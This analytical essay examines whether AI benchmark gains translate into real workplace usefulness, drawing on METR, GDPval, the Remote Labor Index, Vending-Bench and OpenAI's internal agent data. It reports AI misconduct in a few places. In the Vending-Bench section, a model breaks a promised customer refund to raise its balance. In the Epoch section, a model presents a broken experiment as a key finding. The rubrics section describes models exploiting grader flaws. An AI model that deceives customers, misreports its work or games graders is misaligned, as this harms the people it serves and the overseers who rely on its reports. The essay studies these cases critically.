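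Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models were worse than people at scoring arguments. But METR also rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

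A model could be above the bar without producing anything useful, probably because the rating describes the quality of the work, while usefulness also depends on what METR needs. A design might contain a sensible idea but need so many repairs that a researcher would rather start again. It would also have to compete with ideas that METR's staff already had.

Counting useful designs is pass/fail scoring, which can hide progress below the pass mark, as Dong and colleagues showed for agent benchmarks. A count of zero is also weak evidence if the sample is small. If the staff had read 20 designs, for example, finding none useful would be compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. The zero matters most for deciding whether to delegate this work today, but the change in the ratings matters more for a forecast.

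A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" isn't enough to fit a trend, though. The gap has no unit, so we can't say how many more such steps would take a model to the level of METR's best researchers. Models might clear the bar easily next year or stay close to it for several years. Faisal notes that METR has few judgment tasks, and quotes METR's Matt Putz, who calls such tasks "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Putz expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

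Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, but thought much more work was needed to understand this more fully.

METR had already seen a similar contrast within a single model. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. Choosing the wrong measure can make the result useless even if the agent does every later step well.

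Later models have improved, but the published evidence is mostly about tasks whose results can be checked. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on such tasks, mainly because Mythos did well on a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

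Scores on many ordinary benchmarks don't settle the question. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks. METR added a few tests of its own, including Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report, and Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), which tests conceptual reasoning. METR (2026) also used LMCA on Claude Opus 5.5, and says the test comes from a dataset of rated arguments. LMCA may be the same task as the philosophical one in the November update.

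### Research ideas, before and after the experiment

Ideas for experiments are a useful test of judgment because people can rate them at once and find out later whether they were any good. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had 49 researchers in natural language processing write ideas and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate others. Then 79 researchers, including some of those who had written ideas, reviewed the ideas without knowing which were the AI's. For novelty, the AI's ideas averaged 5.6 out of 10 and the researchers' averaged 4.8. But when the model generated 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct.

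For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers randomly assigned ideas from both groups to 43 experts, who carried them out. Each expert spent over 100 hours and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many of the measures.

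Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, so this is poor evidence about current models' ideas. The gap between first impressions and results is less likely to be out of date, because it comes partly from the reviewers. If a developer had rewarded the model for ideas that reviewers liked before testing, training would have favoured ideas that later disappointed. Rewarding it for results instead would have taken over 4,000 hours of skilled work to produce 43 grades.

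Agents can now run many machine-learning experiments themselves, which should make results of this kind much easier to get. Judging some research ideas could then become close to a verifiable task, though this would not help much with an idea for a ten-year medical trial.

### Fiction and its readers

Fiction may have no later result to wait for. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked three leading AI models and writers with postgraduate training to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. A group of 159 experts and ordinary readers compared the passages blind.

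When the models worked from instructions and examples in a prompt, experts strongly preferred the human writing. Their odds of choosing the AI's passage for quality were 0.13 times their odds of choosing the human one. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on individual authors' complete works, the experts preferred the AI's writing, with odds of 1.87 in its favour.

The extra training made the model better at predicting how a given author writes, and experts liked the result, even though the training used no checker or grader. So models can improve at work that people judge without reinforcement learning from checkable answers. But this approach needs good examples to imitate, and a short passage in an established author's style requires less originality than a new novel. The approach may not help an agent that has to choose a research direction nobody has tried.

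### Rubrics and model graders

Developers have also tried to build the missing checker. One approach is to replace a single overall grade with a rubric, a list of specific criteria. Gunjal and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write criteria for each question and another model check the answers against them. With cⱼ equal to 1 if an answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ as the criterion's weight,

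reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

One criterion in a rubric for medical answers might be that the answer tells someone with chest pain to seek emergency care. Training on rubrics raised scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, by more than a quarter compared with training on a single overall mark. But HealthBench is also graded with rubrics, so the result shows only that training on rubrics improves scores on rubrics. Mazeika and colleagues gave up on detailed rubrics for freelance projects because work could satisfy them and still be unprofessional.

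Training against any imperfect grader can eventually make the work worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one large model as the standard of true quality and trained smaller graders to imitate it. They then had a language model write many answers and kept the one that the small grader liked best. As they chose from more and more answers, true quality first rose and then fell, roughly following

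gain in true quality = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved from the model's usual answers, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β reflects how much the grader's errors reduce the gain. The gain peaks at α²/(4β), when d = α/(2β). Halving β doubles both the best possible gain and the distance at which it occurs, but optimizing past that point still does harm. Reinforcement learning against the small graders produced a similar rise and fall.

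Model graders can also make basic mistakes. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that some accepted a single colon as a correct answer, even though they had the right answer to compare it with. Developers can train graders to resist a known trick, but training a model against a grader rewards the model for finding others.

Rubrics and model graders therefore weaken the objection to premise 4 without removing it. They work best when an expert can list in advance what a good answer should contain, as a doctor often can. A list is much less helpful for judging a new research direction, where the grader needs good judgment of its own. METR's argument-scoring task suggests that models still have worse judgment than people. If models catch up, developers could use them to grade millions of attempts, and progress on judgment tasks might speed up suddenly.

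For now, premise 4 is well supported for original work that a machine can check, but only weakly for work that needs judgment. The improvement at designing evaluations supports the premise, since no automatic checker exists for that task. But this is only one task, its ratings are coarse, and Anthropic hasn't shown which part of the training caused the improvement.

### Saturation without an agreed top score

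When a judgment task is scored by agreement with experts, the maximum score depends partly on how much the experts agree with each other. Suppose each expert's rating is the true quality plus independent noise, and any two experts' ratings have a correlation of ρ. A perfect judge's ratings would then correlate at √ρ with any one expert's, or about 0.71 if ρ is 0.5. A model that reached 0.6 would agree with an expert more closely than another expert does, but would still be well short of perfect.

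Benchmark builders can raise the ceiling by averaging the ratings of k experts:

ceiling = √( kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) )

With five experts and the same ρ, it rises to 0.91. Hiring more experts costs more, and averaging their judgments assumes that a story has a true quality. If readers want different things from a story, the average measures its popularity with the readers the builders recruited.

Weak agreement between judges can also make models tie early. In the 2024 study of research ideas, the researchers split the reviewers into two groups and compared their choices of the best and worst ideas. The groups agreed 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With judges like these, a benchmark might stop separating models long before the models stopped improving. That would be stagnation by the definitions used for static tests, though it could easily look like saturation.

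Some benchmarks have no maximum score. When judges compare two stories or two research plans at a time, a model's rating can keep rising as long as the judges prefer its work to that of older models. Once they can no longer tell which of two plans is better, the ratings stop being informative, even if one plan would work and the other would fail.

A list of open problems has a maximum score, but nobody knows in advance whether models can reach it. If a model solves 60 of 100 problems, the other 40 might be beyond what models can do, or the next version might solve them. If Tao is right about scarcity, benchmark builders may also struggle to replace the solved problems with others worth solving.

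## Tests built from paid work and simulated workplaces

Premise 5 is that success on a benchmark carries over to deployment. It is most likely to hold for benchmarks that resemble jobs, because they differ least from the work done in deployment. Some of these benchmarks use tasks that people were once paid to do, and others simulate a workplace.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Who grades, and what passes | First best score | Latest best score |
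|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks that professionals based on their own work, in 44 occupations | Experts who don't know which work is the AI's; it must match or beat the professional's | 47.6% (October 2025) | 74% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 real projects, mostly from freelancers | Three people; a reasonable client would accept the work | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (mid-2026) |
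| Agents' Last Exam | 1,490 tasks from experts' past projects, in 55 fields | Mostly scripts; full marks | 24.0% (June 2026) | 38.2% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| ORGWorld | 56 simulated workdays | Software; every duty done and nothing prohibited | 69.6% (December 2026) | same |
| Epoch Automation Reports | 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work | Epoch AI's standard for its employees | no task acceptable (October 2026) | no model up to standard (November 2026) |

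### Blind comparison with a professional

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from largely digital occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. The task writers had 14 years of experience on average. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a prospective client. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours. Another expert in the same occupation then spends more than an hour ranking the professional's files and the model's without knowing which is which.

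The usual score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 led the first round with 47.6%. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026. How much room for improvement remains is hard to say, because experts agreed with each other on only 71% of comparisons. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked new experts to rate comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of the new ratings favoured the model.

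Some of the rise may also come from tasks that have gone out of date. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the tasks assume a date that has now passed, such as one asking for a forecast of the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model that can search the web may now be able to look up what happened.

Winning a comparison saves less labour than one might think, because a professional still has to check the work and redo the failures. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the total time as

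expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the model's time, R the time to review its work, w the model's win rate and H the professional's own time. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a professional, but at its win rate of 39% the whole procedure took about 360 minutes, only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. With a win rate of 74%, the same formula gives a speed-up of about 1.8. A perfect score would give only 3.6, because reviewing the work would still take 109 minutes.

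The larger savings come when people stop checking the model's work, and whether they can do so safely depends on how bad its worst failures are. Experts rated about 29% of GPT-5's losses as bad or catastrophic, and about 3% as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Since GPT-5 lost at most 61% of comparisons, up to about 2% of its outputs were catastrophic. An office that sent out a hundred unchecked documents a week could therefore send up to about two catastrophic ones. GPT-5 is an old model by now and the rate has probably fallen, but we can't work out by how much from the win rate alone.

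GDPval also helps the models by giving them fuller instructions than workers normally get in many jobs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, leaving out hints such as where to find the relevant data, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the context.

### Work that a client would accept

Manus, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Those six were fairly cheap, so Manus earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2%, according to Mazeika and colleagues. Across all the agents tested, nearly half of the submissions were of poor quality, more than a third were incomplete, and about one in six had corrupted files. Failures included eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes.

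*Beyond the Hype*, an article from the United Nations University, treated this result as a reality check for people who expected AI to take over online work. That was a fair description of the agents of the time, but a poor basis for a forecast. Mazeika and colleagues had also asked graders which of two AI submissions was closer to acceptable. By that measure, newer models were steadily improving, although hardly any of their work was good enough to sell.

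The pass rate then rose too. The Center for AI Safety, one of the two organizations that built the index, reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) had put Fable 5 at 16.1% in early July. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), explains that American export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. The newer figure of 15.8% matches 38 successes out of all 240 projects, so the graders presumably finished the rest.

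Better models account for only part of this. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. In the latest round they had 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes.

If the odds of success keep growing at the rate of those eight months, the best score on the Remote Labor Index will pass 50% in early 2027 and 90% in late 2027. If half of the growth (on a logarithmic scale) came from the improved setup and won't recur, the dates move to about August 2027 and early 2029. These projections rest on only two data points, so the exact months are very uncertain. But the benchmark no longer looks likely to go a decade without saturating.

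Long projects may not take AI any longer to master than short ones, either. The Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a project had taken a person increased. Models could finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take people hours, but they still could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. This weakens premise 3, at least as a claim about all remote work. Even if a time horizon fits software well, it is of little use for predicting which freelance projects models will be able to do next.

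The index also depends on graders who look closely. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was malformed and had no textures. A grader has to open the 3D file in the right program to notice this. An AI judge that the Center for AI Safety had tuned on earlier models scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while human graders scored it at 6.3%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help track progress.

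Human graders also have limits. Mazeika and colleagues report that theirs agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement is easy when almost every project fails. Two people who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. The figure will be more informative once agents produce work that a client might accept, though Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall then.

### Why the two tests disagreed in autumn 2025

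In October 2025, AI's 47.6% success rate on GDPval suggested that it was close to matching professionals, while its 2.5% rate on the Remote Labor Index suggested that it could do almost none of their work. Both tests compared AI's work with a professional's finished work and counted ties as successes, so different passing standards are unlikely to explain much of the gap.

Task length doesn't seem to fully explain the gap between the two benchmarks' scores. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects took people 29 hours on average, compared with seven for GDPval's tasks, and within GDPval, models did worse on longer tasks. But success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall with length. Brand and Burnham also describe a third benchmark, APEX-Agents, whose banking, consulting and law tasks take experts only about two hours. Its best score in February 2026 was 30%, far below GDPval's 74%. Its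 builders had deliberately made the tasks harder for models and had hidden the useful files among irrelevant ones.

The kind of output probably matters most. GDPval mainly requires research and writing, delivered as documents and spreadsheets. Most Remote Labor Index projects produce something to look at or listen to, such as an animation or a product design, because the researchers needed work that graders could judge in a web browser. Models are much better with text. The first agents tested on the index also had a poor setup for making such things, so their scores probably understated what 2025 models could do.

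The gap between GDPval scores and scores on the index grew to about 70 points in February, when the best score on the index was still only 4%. It has probably narrowed since then, but it hasn't closed. GDPval scores have little room left to rise, so from now on the gap will shrink almost automatically as scores on the index rise. That will show that models have got better at multimedia work, but not whether either test predicts what happens in an office.

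Brand and Burnham expect progress on both benchmarks to go with real usefulness. They compare the two with SWE-bench Verified, which covers a narrow part of a programmer's job. They think that if models saturate both benchmarks, people will spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand for freelance services is shifting and that clients are combining skills in new ways. An agent that completed all 240 projects would therefore show that it could do a sample of the work clients wanted several years earlier.

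### Professional work that a script can grade

Paying experts to grade is slow and expensive. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to keep tasks realistic without using expert graders. More than 250 experts contributed projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. The agent works on a virtual computer with professional software, and a script compares its files with the expert's. For a file that controls a cutting machine, the script might give a score of zero if the tool would collide with anything, and otherwise measure how accurate the finished part would be.

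The benchmark accepts only tasks that a script can grade. Sun and colleagues would reject "design an RPG game with monsters", for example, because no script could judge whether the game was any good. They would accept a request to reproduce a particular existing game, since the script can compare the maps and characters. But a studio pays a designer for the first task. Although the benchmark covers 55 fields, more than any other discussed here, in each of them it tends to leave out the judgment tasks that are hardest to reconcile with premise 4.

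In the first results, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 earned full marks on 24.0% of tasks, though the same combination scored 82% on Terminal-Bench. No agent passed more than one of the 38 tasks in the hardest group. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Agents often wrote a quick script when the job called for specialized software. These failures seem to come more from a lack of professional knowledge than from small errors adding up.

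On Snorkel AI's later leaderboard for *Agents' Last Exam*, Claude Opus 5.5 is first with 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra is second with 34.2%. The public set had changed slightly, from 152 tasks to 147, but a gain of 14 points within months suggests that this benchmark may saturate too.

Sun and colleagues believe that saturation would mean AI could do the underlying work well enough for industry to adopt it. Their benchmark's wide coverage makes this more plausible than it would be for a test of programming alone. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that wide coverage is a mistake. Because AI's impact is very uneven, they think a test of frontier models should concentrate on the fields where those models will matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity. Their benchmark, GDPx, deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This is sensible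 for comparing expensive models, but it is the wrong choice for supporting Sun and colleagues' strong conclusion, which also covers ordinary work.

### A simulated day at the office

None of these tests requires the agent to deal with colleagues. *TheAgentCompany* put agents in a simulated software company in 2024, and ORGWorld goes further by adding new tasks and events while the agent is still working on earlier ones. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%. Of the 18 models, 13 completed less than 20%.

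These percentages match 39 and 31 of the 56 days. With so few days, the difference between the top two could easily be luck, but the leaders are much too far ahead of the rest for luck to explain it.

The all-or-nothing rule helps explain why the gap in scores is so large. With 20 independent requirements a day, a model that met each one 92% of the time would complete about 20% of days, while a model that met each one 98% of the time would complete about 67%. The weaker model would make one or two mistakes a day, and the stronger one would make a mistake every two or three days. As employees they might not seem very far apart, but the difference could matter a great deal to an employer who can't supervise the agent.

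The simulated colleagues are the weak point of ORGWorld. Barres et al. note that they follow behaviour the builders scripted in advance. Scripts make the days repeatable and easy to grade, and a model that fails among scripted colleagues would very likely fail among real ones. Success is weaker evidence of how a model would do in a real workplace, because a real colleague may misunderstand a message in a way nobody planned, or agree to something in the corridor and forget it.

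### Partial credit and acceptable work

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks its staff knew well, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The staff judged the results by the standards they apply to people's work. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. But according to Hong and colleagues, Epoch AI would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision.

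One failure shows how both can be true. When asked to carry out a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of the tested models' responses so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented this result as an important finding about the models. Someone could earn credit for running the experiment, analysing the data and writing it up clearly, even if the conclusion was worthless.

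An average score can rise for a long time before any work is usable. Suppose a task has 20 criteria, the model meets each one independently with the same probability, and the client accepts only work that meets them all.

| Average share of criteria met | Share of work that is acceptable |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

When the model's score rises from 65% to 90%, one piece of work in eight becomes acceptable. A further rise to 99% makes most of the work acceptable. An employer who tried the model at 80% and again at 90% might reasonably conclude that it would never be much use, shortly before it became useful.

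Real scores don't jump this sharply, because success on one criterion isn't independent of success on the others. OSWorld 2.0 is a harder successor to the desktop benchmark. Its leaderboard reports both the share of checkpoints an agent passes and the share of tasks on which it passes them all, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* lists Claude Opus 5 as passing 78% of checkpoints and completing 44% of tasks. If the roughly 27 checkpoints per task were independent, it would have completed only about one task in a thousand. Success therefore depends heavily on the task, as it did on Li and colleagues' command-line benchmark.

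The two measures can rank systems differently. On the same benchmark, raising Claude Opus 5's reasoning effort from "high" to "xhigh" increased its partial score from 69% to 73% but lowered the share of tasks it completed from 37% to 33%. With only 108 tasks, that drop may be noise. Still, a developer who trained for partial credit could raise the published average without the system finishing any more work for customers.

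There is also evidence that AI's usefulness grows gradually. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers rate AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks, collecting over 60,000 ratings. They found little sign of abrupt jumps in narrow groups of tasks, and mostly saw broad, continuous improvement. AI could still improve suddenly on single tasks, since sudden gains that come at different times can add up to a gradual overall trend.

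Epoch AI has already removed a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and the staff partly automate that step in their daily work. This is about the most direct support premise 5 could get, because the people who graded the test then changed how they worked. But it is one small task, and none of the six models in Hong's November follow-up met the standard for an employee.

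### The simulated shop and the real one

Vending-Bench and Project Vend come closest to testing premise 5 directly, because one simulates a business and the other is a real business of the same kind. Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published Vending-Bench in February 2025. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for months. It has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried finished with $844. But every model failed in some runs, often after the model misread a delivery date or forgot an order.

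That spring Anthropic and Andon Labs put a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and the shop lost money. The model was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave discount codes to staff who asked for them, and for a while told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also didn't take a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15.

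The model was newer than the one that had beaten a person in the simulation, so a lack of general ability is an unlikely explanation. The customers were different. In Vending-Bench, a formula determined how much they bought based on things like the price and the season, so a model could have reached the top of the leaderboard without ever having to refuse a discount. Anthropic's staff could talk to the shopkeeper, and they soon found it easy to persuade.

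Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. The shop mostly stopped losing money after Anthropic introduced newer models, better records of stock and customers, and a rule that the agent must check costs before quoting a price. The gap between simulation and reality narrowed, partly because of ordinary business procedures that a benchmark score wouldn't reflect. People could still talk the agent into bad ideas. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded the agent running a similar machine in their newsroom to give away its stock, including a PlayStation.

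Scores in the simulation kept rising as well, though sometimes through conduct a shop owner would not want. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 set a record on the second version of Vending-Bench, turning $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year. It had been told to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. Among other things, it promised a customer a refund, decided not to pay it, and counted the money as saved. The simulated customer had no way to complain to the bank or warn other customers.

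## Agents in daily use at AI companies and on real code

The vending machines were a tiny business. AI companies have much more evidence about deployment from their own offices, where researchers give work to coding agents all day. In autumn 2026, OpenAI published two sets of figures on how often the agents finish that work. Because nobody chose these tasks for testing and a failure wastes a researcher's time, the figures are about as direct a check on premise 5 as anyone has for software and research.

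### How OpenAI scored its researchers' requests

The first set is in the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI used an AI agent, which it calls an agentic classifier, to judge whether coding agents had done what researchers asked. It grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long each would take a person. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and left out any chart point based on fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users.

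These choices probably inflate the success rates slightly. Outcomes are easier to establish for tasks with a clear result, such as a script that either runs or doesn't, and agents tend to do better on those tasks. AI judges can also score work too highly. The one that the Center for AI Safety tuned for freelance projects gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that people gave it. Neither problem would distort the trend much if it stayed about the same from month to month.

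Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in the last six months of data, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. If someone notices when an agent needs correcting, it can still save a researcher most of a day.

OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. "Under human direction" allows for all the steering, so it would be a serious mistake to take the announcement to mean a time horizon of several days.

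### From 23% to 46%

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the share of tasks that agents finished without intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures in the middle columns below. The last column applies METR's formula to the middle of each range, with the same trend and slope as the earlier schedule for long-task benchmarks.

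| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | METR's trend, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | about 90% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | about 83% |

Agents that should pass about nine in ten benchmark tasks of this length finished fewer than half of the tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them. But success rates on real work also rose quickly. The odds of success grew 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer ones, so these results show no sign of progress stalling as tasks get longer, at least up to eight hours.

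It is unclear how much of the rise came from better agents. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, and success rates vary widely by type of task. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

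When success rates differ this much, the average can rise without any agent improving. If researchers delegated only these two types of task, and monitoring grew from 20% to 50% of the total, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 52%. Something like this may have happened, because OpenAI saw notable growth between January and August in the use of agents for monitoring runs. But a change in the mix is unlikely to explain the full 23-point gain on two-to-four-hour tasks, which would have required 43% of all the work to move from serving code to monitoring.

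Agents do badly at writing code for serving models, even though the best of them pass over 95% of SWE-bench Verified. This is possibly because serving code has to be fast, work on particular hardware, and fit a large private system that the agent has never seen. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which are bug reports with tests attached, involve much less of this.

Researchers use the agents heavily despite the failures. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, up from 3.1 in mid-August. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of computation a day at list prices, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

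This can make sense even when an agent fails more than half the time, as long as checking its work is quick. But runtime and spending don't show whether the output was good, and the people interviewed still complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

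Anthropic's closest figure, which measures something different, is its estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that the estimate weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. A company could raise this share just by delegating more, even if its agents succeeded no more often, so comparing 26% with 46% doesn't show which company's agents are better.

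### Twelve minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the companies' data to attack forecasts based on time horizons. Naam compares the 80% horizon that benchmarks predict with the 80% horizon on work inside the company:

ratio = horizon predicted from benchmarks / horizon on internal work

The ratio is 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Naam takes Google's figures from the Gemini 4 Argon model card. For the forecasts in *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI progress accelerates sharply, the ratios are 111 and 114. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either the scenario or the extrapolations implied.

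For the numerator of the ratio, Naam uses an estimate instead of a METR measurement, converting a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into the horizon METR would be expected to find. For the best model available on September 1, this gives 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

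The ratios of 33 and 41 come from matching each company's data to the models behind it rather than to the best model in the world. If the internal horizons are the same ones, the matched predictions are six or seven hours, and the choice of model changes the ratio about fourfold. Naam was right to lead with the smaller ratios, since an agent's record at OpenAI shouldn't be used to judge a better model that OpenAI's researchers weren't using.

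A 12-minute horizon may look impossible for agents that finish 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. It isn't, because 80% is a much higher bar and success on real work falls off slowly with length. We can check this by fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two groups of tasks, treating them as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
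| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The October estimate of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, so the ratio's denominator seems about right. But the 80% horizon is very sensitive to small errors in the success rates, because both groups of tasks have rates below 50% and the curve has to be extrapolated far to reach 80%. If the two October rates were each wrong by one percentage point in opposite directions, the 80% horizon could be between 9 and 25 minutes, while the 50% horizon would stay within about 15 minutes of its estimate. Results for shorter tasks would make the estimate of the 80% horizon much more precise.

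*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for the model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It reports that AI is automating some components of the work but that people remain involved.

### Possible explanations for the gap

Naam thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because their builders need results they can grade automatically. He does not blame METR, which has been trying to fix the problem. In an addendum, Naam considers three other explanations: that the index might not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic might just be far ahead, and that some tasks are impossible.

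The index is certainly a poor predictor of time horizons. When Ho and colleagues used their version of it to predict METR's results, the typical error was probably more than a factor of two. The newest models also score beyond the range in which anyone has checked the conversion well, and analysts using different methods on the same data have calculated 80% horizons that differ by a factor of ten. Still, only an unusually large conversion error could account for the whole 33-fold gap, which is five doublings, or about 25 points on the index.

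A better comparison would leave out the index and use METR's own results. One could reply to Naam that results on the costlier tasks in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues come closer to OpenAI's figures. If so, part of the gap comes from using cheap benchmark tasks, and builders can reduce it by paying for better ones.

For its agents to already work as well as the forecasts say, Anthropic would need a 33-fold lead, or 18 months at METR's latest doubling time. That is hard to believe when OpenAI's best model roughly tied with Anthropic's on the index in November. But outsiders can't check, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data on delegated tasks and redacted most of the key evidence from METR's assessment. Naam calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

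Impossible tasks could explain more of the gap than one might expect. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a training run that no change to the code can fix, or to find an effect that doesn't exist. Benchmark builders try to remove tasks like these. If a fraction q of delegated tasks is impossible, then

observed success = (1 − q) × success on possible tasks

If q is 15%, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. On METR's curve, with the slope used for the earlier schedule, this value of q cuts the 80% horizon by four-fifths but the 50% horizon by only a third. If q were above 20%, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. Nobody outside OpenAI knows q, but the 80% horizon's greater sensitivity to it is a good reason to prefer the 50% horizon when comparing benchmarks with real work.

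The gap is smaller at 50%, where METR's trend implies a horizon of about 35 hours for October 2026, 16 times the 2 hours 13 minutes on OpenAI's tasks.

### A late curve or a slower one

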